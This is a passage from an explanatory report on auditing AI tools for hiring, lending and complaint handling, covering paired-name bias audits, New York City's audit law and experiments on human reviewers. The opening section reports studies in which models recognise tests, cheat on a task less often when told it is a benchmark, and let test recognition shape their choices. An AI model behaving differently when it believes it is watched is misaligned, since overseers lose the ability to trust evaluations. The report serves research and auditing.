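All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers, but models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did best. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of standard tests as tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It misidentified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

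A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused about 4 percentage points more often after their reasoning had described the prompt as a safety test. The increase was under 1 point, and could be due to chance, when their reasoning had described it as a test of ability.

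Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, unexpectedly found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the agents they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing changed the results a lot. Scores moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was right or wrong. A model that guesses wrongly what the tester wants may therefore look less safe than it is.

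The newest models may be more sensitive to the mention of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, run in November, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

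Anthropic audited a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. But the company gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

In the worst case for the bank, the chatbot never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the 29,956 test conversations, only about 300 of them are evidence of how it treats customers, and the upper limit on its failure rate with customers rises from 0.01% back to about 1%. If it recognises all of them, clean tests set no upper limit, however many the bank runs.

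Making the tests more realistic helps a lot, while running more of the same kind would help little. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests at most 2.6 times as often as real ones, which would be about 14% of replays. Even if the chatbot behaved perfectly in all of those, 29,956 replays without a failure would still rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 8,600 or higher.

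## Paired-application audits for discrimination in hiring and lending

In a paired-application audit, the auditor sends the model two applications that differ only in a protected trait such as race or sex, or in a signal of that trait, and compares the outcomes over many pairs. The comparison is needed because no single output reveals discrimination. A model can reject a job applicant politely and without a false statement, and a reader could not tell whether the same person would have got an interview under another name.

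Economists first used the method on human employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with typically White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Models are easier to test than employers because an employer might notice receiving the same résumé twice.

### Gaps and ratios

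Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named profile got a "yes", *c* the number in which only the Black-named one did, and *N* the number of all pairs, then

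selection-rate gap = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

For GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, this was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 2.4. The interval is narrow because the model gave both versions the same answer in the other 94% of pairs, so the difference in those pairs was zero. If the model gives a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the score gap, which is the average difference between the two versions' scores.

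The selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The four-fifths rule, a guideline used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

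A small score gap can produce a low ratio if the employer is selective. Suppose a model scores 10,000 résumés under two names. The scores average 61 with name A and 59 with name B, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Who gets an interview | Name A | Name B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of all 20,000 | 5,398 | 4,602 | 85% |
| Top 10% | 1,174 | 826 | 70% |
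| Top 1% | 126 | 74 | 59% |

The same 2-point gap in average scores passes the four-fifths rule when half the applicants get an interview but fails it when a tenth do. Because high scores are rare, losing 2 points disqualifies a larger share of the applicants who would otherwise pass when the cut-off is high. An auditor who reports only the average gap, or uses a lower cut-off than the employer does, will understate the effect.

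The auditor also has to allow for run-to-run variation, for example by sending some applications twice under the same name. If 3% of decisions change between identical copies, some of the changes between copies with different names are also due to chance.

### Hiring audits, old and new

Early audits produced conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler and colleagues found moderate race and gender disparities in favour of women and minorities among applicants for teaching jobs.

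Gao and colleagues found that the direction of racial bias changed between older and newer models. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but their evidence for the old bias comes from a single model, GPT-3.5, the only one they tested from 2023.

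The net gap also doesn't show how often the name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points overall, but it gave the two applications different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), and in about 1,460 of those the White name did better. Some of these differences may be numerical noise, but in the rest the result depended on the applicant's name.

In the best test of current models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. After correction for multiple tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference. In hiring, the callback gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the interval around that estimate excludes gaps close to GPT-3.5's 2.1 points.

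The researchers also planted artificial disparities in some of the data to test whether the audit could detect them. It detected the large disparities but could not reliably detect the smallest. The study used only 12 basic profiles per field, though its minimal prompts may be a greater limitation.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that testing with a minimal prompt can miss discrimination. In every test, they instructed the models not to discriminate, and in a simple set-up the gaps were close to zero. When they added the name, location and culture statement of a real company, Meta, and kept the same instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking for written reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when they told the models to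 accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all set-ups, gaps reached 12 points and were always in favour of Black and female candidates.

The gap persisted after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's culture statement, so those phrases alone do not explain it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

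All these models are old now, and newer ones may do better. But the null result for current models comes from prompts without company context, so it doesn't show that they would pass this harder test. An employer should audit the exact prompt it uses, including the company description and the instruction about how many people to accept.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model than changing the prompt. They found the directions in its internal states that correspond to race and gender and set every applicant's value along them to the midpoint, which cut the gaps to below 2.5 points. This method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a model can't use it.

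### Mortgage audits

In an early lending audit, Bowen and colleagues built 6,000 test applications from 1,000 real mortgage records, varied the stated race and credit score, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. Real applications given to a model rarely state the applicant's race, so in *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood instead.

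One audit used 8,373 real home loan applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. It paired each with a copy that moved the home to a mostly White area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region and left the applicant's finances unchanged. Three of the four small open models tested denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies, which means it approved the originals 69% as often.

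The prompt stated the minority share of the local population as a number, which a careful lender would leave out. The experiment therefore shows how these models respond when given that number, but it is weaker evidence of how they respond to subtler signals, such as a postcode. The models also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones.

The more original finding is that even when a model denied both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the one in the minority area. Mistral-7B did this too, although its denial rates were almost equal, so an audit of decisions alone would have cleared it. Instructions against bias did not reliably help. Across the models, they widened the gap in how often the reason was "Other", which leaves applicants with no way to know what to fix before they reapply.

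### Why the direction changes

Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both the hiring and the mortgage audits, favoured Black names for interviews but penalised mostly Black areas for mortgages, so the model's age or training cannot fully explain the difference. The audits also differ in their task and in how they signal race. A model trained to avoid racial bias may treat a name as sensitive but a population percentage as ordinary information about risk.

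Audit results also depend on which outcome is measured. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and the male versions got estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average. In contrast, most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested preferred women for interviews.

Part of the disagreement comes from the audits themselves. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models declared a tie every time. When asked the request's purpose, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also declared ties between applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference, but a test that always ends in a tie can't measure one either. The researchers got usable rankings only by mixing candidates of different quality, so that no single prompt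 looked like an audit.

The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking at least as much as their race did. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. In another part of the study, new wording had an effect of 0.01 points on the ratings of Black applicants, on a five-point scale, after Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the groups having received different applications. Before that correction, the new wording seemed to lower the ratings by 0.32 points.

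With this many choices, a vendor could run several audits and publish the most flattering one. An employer can guard against that by fixing the prompt, cut-off and comparisons before anyone sees a result. The audit should also vary something that ought to affect the tool's output. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) removes or adds a qualification, such as experience with databases, and runs each résumé 20 times. If a tool's output doesn't change when a required qualification is missing, the fact that it also doesn't change with the applicant's name is weak evidence that the tool evaluates applicants fairly.

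### Preference for text by the same model

Generative systems add a bias that scorecards do not have. Many applicants now write their résumés with a language model, and the employer's model may rate résumés in its own style more highly, much as LLM judges can favour answers from models in their own family.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written before generative AI tools were common and had models rewrite the summary at the top of each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After controlling for writing quality, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This figure is the difference between two probabilities, so at 82% a model would pick its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs and the human one in 9. Models sometimes picked their own summary even when human readers preferred the human one.

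In simulated shortlists, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen. Each simulation put both versions of the same five people into one pool with four places, so the choice depended almost entirely on style. Real applicants differ in experience, which should shrink the effect.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text cut its self-preference from 82% to 61%. A majority vote between GPT-4o and two very small models cut it to 30%, which Xu and colleagues present as a practical remedy. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have cut it to 41%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the choice more random, which doesn't help employers identify good candidates.

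A newer study suggests that models favor their own writing only modestly when they see the whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of those models score the results out of ten. With the CV attached, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. On the CV alone, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones, a gap about ten times as large as the strongest self-preference.

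The preference can still keep people from getting interviews. In the worst combination, where weaker candidates used a favoured model and stronger ones a disfavoured model, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place. Small models that run free on a laptop did worst, so the preference probably hurts applicants who don't pay for a better one. A name-swapping audit cannot detect this preference, because both versions of an application contain the same text apart from the name.

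### What a changed name leaves out

Names are a limited signal because they also suggest social class, and a model may react more strongly to other cues. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college alumni group, the open models they tested favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect, and other work in which nine open models could infer identity from résumés without names.

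Adding more cues makes the test more realistic but harder to interpret. Keita and colleagues varied names, pronouns, memberships and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they separated these cues in a smaller test, the name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third to three fifths of the salary gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

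Traits can also interact. If a tool adds 2 points for Black women and deducts 2 for Black men, the average racial gap is zero. To catch this, the auditor has to compare each combination of traits separately, which takes more pairs and produces more false alarms.

Selection rates also don't measure differences in what the model writes. In Keita and colleagues' study, the recommendations described female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for drive, largely because the models repeated the descriptions they had been given. A tool might also invite an equally qualified man and woman to interview but suggest asking the man about technical work and the woman about coping with pressure. To test for this, an employer could generate questions for both versions of each résumé and have people sort the questions by topic without seeing the names.

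The model usually determines only part of the outcome. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which software extracts facts from the CV, converts them to numbers, scores them and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final choice. An audit of the scoring step alone would not detect that the extraction step had dropped a foreign degree. Nor would it show whether the recruiter will correct a biased shortlist or follow it.

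### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. These audits usually compare outcomes across groups of applicants instead of submitting matched pairs. The auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio by sex, race and combinations of the two for tools that select people, and the share of each group above the median score for tools that give scores. The law sets no passing threshold and doesn't cover age or disability.

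The median is a poor cutoff for selective employers. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144* that this measure misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. In the earlier example, the ratio is 85% at the median but 70% for the top 10%, so the published audit would look fine even if the employer interviewed only that top group.

Missing data can also hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 84%. If another 50 women did not state their sex and 15 of them advanced, the true ratio is 76%, below the 80% threshold. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and concluded that missing data of this kind could often conceal a violation.

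They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. That doesn't prove the rest broke the law. Wright and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024) that employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tool is covered, so an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption.

The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale,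 says the enforcement agency has more money, more staff and a new data division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

A paired audit would add information about causes. An impact ratio of 75% could mean that the tool penalises women or that the women who applied had less relevant experience. Even with a ratio of 100%, the tool might deduct 2 points from women who would otherwise have scored 2 points higher than the men. Changing only the name would reveal the deduction. A paired audit also works before launch and doesn't require applicants to state their race or sex. If names change the answer about as often as they did for GPT-3.5, about 2,200 pairs would measure the gap to within 1 point.

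A paired audit can't replace the impact ratio, though, because some disparities show up only in the results for real applicants. If a tool marks people down for career breaks, and more women than men have taken one, it will reject more women while treating every matched pair identically.

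## Experiments on human reviewers

Many of the methods described so far send difficult cases to a person, so they depend on what that person does. To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice it, have time to look into it, work out the right answer and have the authority to overrule the tool. Suppose a tool writes 100 bad complaint summaries. The handler notices a problem in 70% of them, has time to look into 80% of those, works out the right answer in 90% of the cases she looks into, and has the authority to change the output in 90% of the cases she solves. Although each of these rates is at least 70%, she corrects only about 45 of the 100 summaries.

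Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the system did not flag. A handler makes an error of commission by telling the widow she paid late because the summary wrongly says so, and an error of omission by missing her husband's death because the summary left it out.

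Human reviewers often lack time and authority. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the university's Ford School (2025). HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by a German research institute, describes banks that sort loan applications with a traffic-light system. Front-desk staff, who talk to the applicant, generally cannot change a green or red result. Only yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who can change the result. These systems mostly follow fixed rules, but a bank could use a generative tool in the same way, and the staff who know the applicant best would still be unable to overrule it.

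### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased AI

The most relevant experiment with professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 people who work in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "fair" AI, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that discriminated.

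The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes doing sums and decided how much money to return to a lender. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had got more sums right, and bankers earned more if their borrower had paid back more. The researchers trained both AIs on the applicants' results. The fair AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The generic AI also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants saw a grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

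Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one, though neither group followed the AI much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, roughly the rate expected if they followed the AI in one choice out of ten and ignored it in the rest. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject automated advice, rather than automation bias.

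Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women, although they had rated gender the least important characteristic. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The initial preference was presumably small, since such weak advice reversed it. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against Italians.

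The professionals probably didn't stop the discrimination partly because it isn't visible in a single pair of candidates. Choosing a man over a woman with a slightly worse interview score looks reasonable, and the pattern appears only over many decisions. They also had no financial reason to override the generic AI, because following it would have paid them more than their own choices did. In later interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would at least make the pattern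 visible.

Both AIs were random forests, which make predictions by combining the results of many decision trees, so the experiment doesn't show how well people review generated text. Reviewers of generated text should also find it difficult to see discrimination one case at a time, because that difficulty doesn't depend on the kind of model. But the low rate of compliance may not carry over, because these participants saw only grades, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible.

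### Screening résumés in four minutes

Participants in an American experiment followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide how often it favoured each group. They based its moderate bias on tests of three real embedding models.

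The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| Advice | AI favoured White candidates | Participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

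When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against White candidates lowered the chance of a mostly White selection by about 45 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate how much a recruiter would defer to the AI. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one, and those in a hurry had good reason to let it decide. The participants came from an online research platform, and most were not professional recruiters. In the European experiment, the applicants visibly differed, the participants did similar work for a living, and their pay depended on the choice. Any of these differences could explain why one group followed the AI closely and the other barely did, so a bank can't apply a general rate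 of automation bias from the literature to its own staff.

To try to reduce stereotyping, Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before seeing the résumés. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants' choices were up to 13% less stereotyped, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

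### Reviewing rewritten résumés

A reviewer who checks generated text has to find the errors herself, unlike one who accepts or rejects a recommendation. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) measured how well such checking works when a model rewrites résumés to suit a job advertisement. Takano wrote ten fictitious résumés and two advertisements for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé for each of its advertisements three times under each of three conditions, 180 runs in total.

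In the baseline condition, the model received an ordinary request to improve the résumé. In the guardrail condition, the request also included instructions not to add unsupported facts, drop limiting words, reinterpret experience or hide gaps. In the review condition, the model received the same ordinary request as in the baseline, and then a person corrected its output. An LLM judge from another vendor counted the unsupported claims.

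| Condition | Résumés with at least one unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Guardrail | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Human review | 75.0% | 2.82 |

The reviewer worked under better conditions than most employees. She had a list of every true claim in the original résumé and a list of plausible qualifications the candidate did not have. She followed a fixed order of checks, could change anything that was wrong, and stopped after two to two and a half hours to avoid fatigue. Three quarters of the résumés still contained an unsupported claim when she finished. She had the right answers and the authority to use them, so the main obstacle was probably noticing the errors.

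How many she removed depended on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names or other identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Qualifications on the list of things the candidate lacks | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Inflated or altered claims | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new claims without support | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |

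A résumé with an invented name looks wrong at a glance, but when "basic Python" becomes "Python", the sentence still reads well, and reviewers can spot the change only by comparing it with the original. The perfect detection rate for invented identities is based on only six cases, so the true rate could be as low as about 61%.

Takano also gave every job advertisement one tempting requirement that the candidate did not meet. In the 57 résumés where the judge could measure the effect, the model's drafts falsely claimed that the candidate met the requirement in 27 (47%), and the reviewed versions did so in only 1. The reviewer may have done so well because her instructions ended with a check of each job requirement against the résumé. A specific instruction to look for one kind of error seems to work better than a general instruction to be careful.

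The experiment has several weaknesses. The only reviewer was Takano, who designed the test, so the removal rates describe one motivated person. She accidentally approved one résumé without editing it, and one of her reviews introduced a new error. The résumés were synthetic and probably tidier than real ones. The counts also depend on the LLM judge, which Takano checked on only 20 résumés. It was right about 18 of them, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. All their disagreements concerned borderline embellishments, so some of the 111 new claims that "survived" may be phrases she read and considered acceptable.

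The difference between 75.0% and 50.0% could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a guardrail works better than a reviewer. It provides much stronger evidence that neither is enough alone. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, invented no identities with the baseline prompt but still made at least one unsupported claim in 18 of 20 résumés.

Employers might want to check the résumés of career changers most closely. The model altered roles or responsibilities 36 times in 12 versions of a résumé that combined German legal practice with localisation (adapting products for other countries), but only 12 times in 12 versions of one that combined graphic design with web development. Takano used only one résumé for each combination, so the difference is worth investigating but doesn't yet establish a pattern.

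Reviewers can do much better when they already know what the text should say. A doctor who was in the room, for example, can remember what the patient said. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions may still be particularly hard to catch.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

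Credit analysts often have to check statements about subjects they don't know. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and an OpenAI model from 2023 had got 75% of the questions right. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

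In the first of two studies, 192 people gave their own answer with a probability, questioned the model, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. They were somewhat able to tell good answers from bad ones. A person who began at 50% would typically have ended up 82% confident in the model's answer if it was right and 69% confident if it was wrong, so a reviewer would approve it in either case.

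The second study gave people more time and paid them more. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, at $17.50 per question. For each question, they saw the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. One group also got a list of points to research, written by the model. Accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, so about 16 hours of research per freelancer did not improve on the model's 75%. The freelancers must have overturned about as many right answers as wrong ones.

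The freelancers' research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and a freelancer who confirmed two of them may have counted this as support for the conclusion, although the error was elsewhere. An analyst could make the same mistake with the manufacturer's credit memo by confirming that revenue was $54 million and then trusting the sentence about the operating margin.

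Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen it, while two others scored below 60%. The group is too small to show that people research better alone, but its results suggest that seeing the answer first helped the other 106 very little.

These participants had no expertise in the subjects, and no single document contained the answer. Complaint handlers should do better because they have the letter in front of them and know the bank's products. The result applies more to open-ended claims in credit memos, for instance about why an industry's margins will recover.

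### Designs for review

**Deciding first** means the reviewer records her own judgment before seeing the tool's. It is the best-known of the cognitive forcing techniques, which are meant to interrupt automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these techniques reduce over-reliance more dependably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems. Recchia and colleagues also had everyone answer first, and people still moved towards wrong answers. Their study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so answering first may have helped a little.

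Deciding first also uses most of the time the tool was supposed to save. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people give worse ratings to systems that make them deliberate, even when their decisions improve. A bank could reserve the method for consequential decisions, like loan refusals, and a random sample of the others.

**Highlighted source passages** make checking quicker, so reviewers may do more of it. The evidence favors showing sources over showing explanations. *Is That Clear?* cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and others in which explanations could increase people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that people who saw sources in that experiment were also more confident in their own answers, although the model did not explain how the sources supported its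 claims.

*AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This could also explain why the analysts in the trial by Guo and colleagues liked seeing the two figures side by side. Three paragraphs about the borrower's prospects would have taken longer to read without giving them anything to compare.

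Takano suggests software that matches each sentence of the new résumé to the original and marks any dropped qualifiers. This targets the errors she missed most often, but she did not test it. Highlighting also helps only with what the output contains. To catch the missing bereavement, the software would have to mark the parts of the customer's letter that the summary leaves out, and the handler would then have to decide which of them matter.

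**Seeded errors** are mistakes that the bank plants in a sample of outputs to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 50 errors over a month, and reviewers catch 30. Their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 72%. If they also found 90 real errors that month, there were probably about 150 in total (90/0.6), of which about 60 got through. This estimate is only valid if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. In Takano's experiment, the measured catch rate would have been 100% if only invented names had been planted, but just over half if only dropped qualifiers had been. The bank also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anything reaches a customer.

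Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did tasks such as summarising an article, using a model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and to skip reading the material first. A bank could look for the same habits in its logs. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, the unqualified candidate worked like a planted error. Participants selected this candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), although the AI never recommended them. Random choices would have included the candidate 60% of the time, so most people were paying attention, but a noticeable minority of decisions were careless. Neither experiment tested whether people become more careful when they know about planted errors.

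**A second reviewer**, like a second LLM judge, helps only if they notice errors that the first one misses. A dropped qualifier that one person overlooks is probably easy for anyone to overlook, so a second reviewer as good as Takano would probably catch less than 54.5% of the dropped qualifiers she missed.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people graded 60 outputs of a language-model application without seeing each other's verdicts. They agreed on 83.3%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.359 because chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. Such disagreements are useful to a bank because they show where its rubric is unclear or where one reviewer missed something. This works only if the second reviewer grades independently, since a reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved an output may defer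 to the colleague, much as people defer to software.

### Whether requiring human review can do harm

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that such policies can make matters worse. Green found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and relying on a safeguard that doesn't work legitimises flawed systems and lets agencies shift the blame to the staff who operate them.

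Takano's figures show how this could happen in a business. The reviewer removed 59% of the unsupported claims, but the reviewed résumés still contained 2.82 on average, whereas the originals contained none because they were the standard of truth. A recruitment agency that would have used the tool anyway would get more accurate résumés by adding the reviewer, but one that adopted the tool only because a person would check the output would end up with less accurate résumés than it had before.

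Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, accept that human overseers may rely too much on the AI and may lack time or knowledge, but still prefer to have the extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also value oversight because it makes a person answerable for the decision, which software cannot be. Green worries that this person may have had no real chance to prevent the error. Whether reviewers are held responsible should depend on their working conditions. It is fair to hold a risk analyst responsible for a loan if she had the whole file, an afternoon to read it and the power to refuse, but it is not fair to treat a handler who has to approve 300 summaries a day the same way.

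Takano defends human review by arguing that it catches different errors from a guardrail, so the two work best together. The experiment supports this less than she suggests. She says that review guaranteed there would be no invented identities, which no prompt did, but the résumés written with the guardrail had no invented identities either, and no dropped qualifiers. The reviewer did better only on the tempting job requirements. After review, 1 of 57 résumés falsely claimed that the candidate met the requirement, compared with 3 of 57 with the guardrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

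Using both the guardrail and a human reviewer would probably still help, because the reviewer could remove some of the errors that the guardrail misses. If the reviewer removed 54.5% of them, about 0.4 unsupported claims per résumé would remain instead of 0.92. Takano has not yet tested the combination. Her estimate that the guardrail would cut the reviewer's work by 86% is too optimistic, because the reviewer would have fewer errors to correct but just as much text to read, and might pay less attention as errors became rarer.

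The case for layers is stronger when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. HIIG quotes a bank adviser who would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually. No guardrail or hallucination detector would have made that exception, because the automated result contained nothing false.

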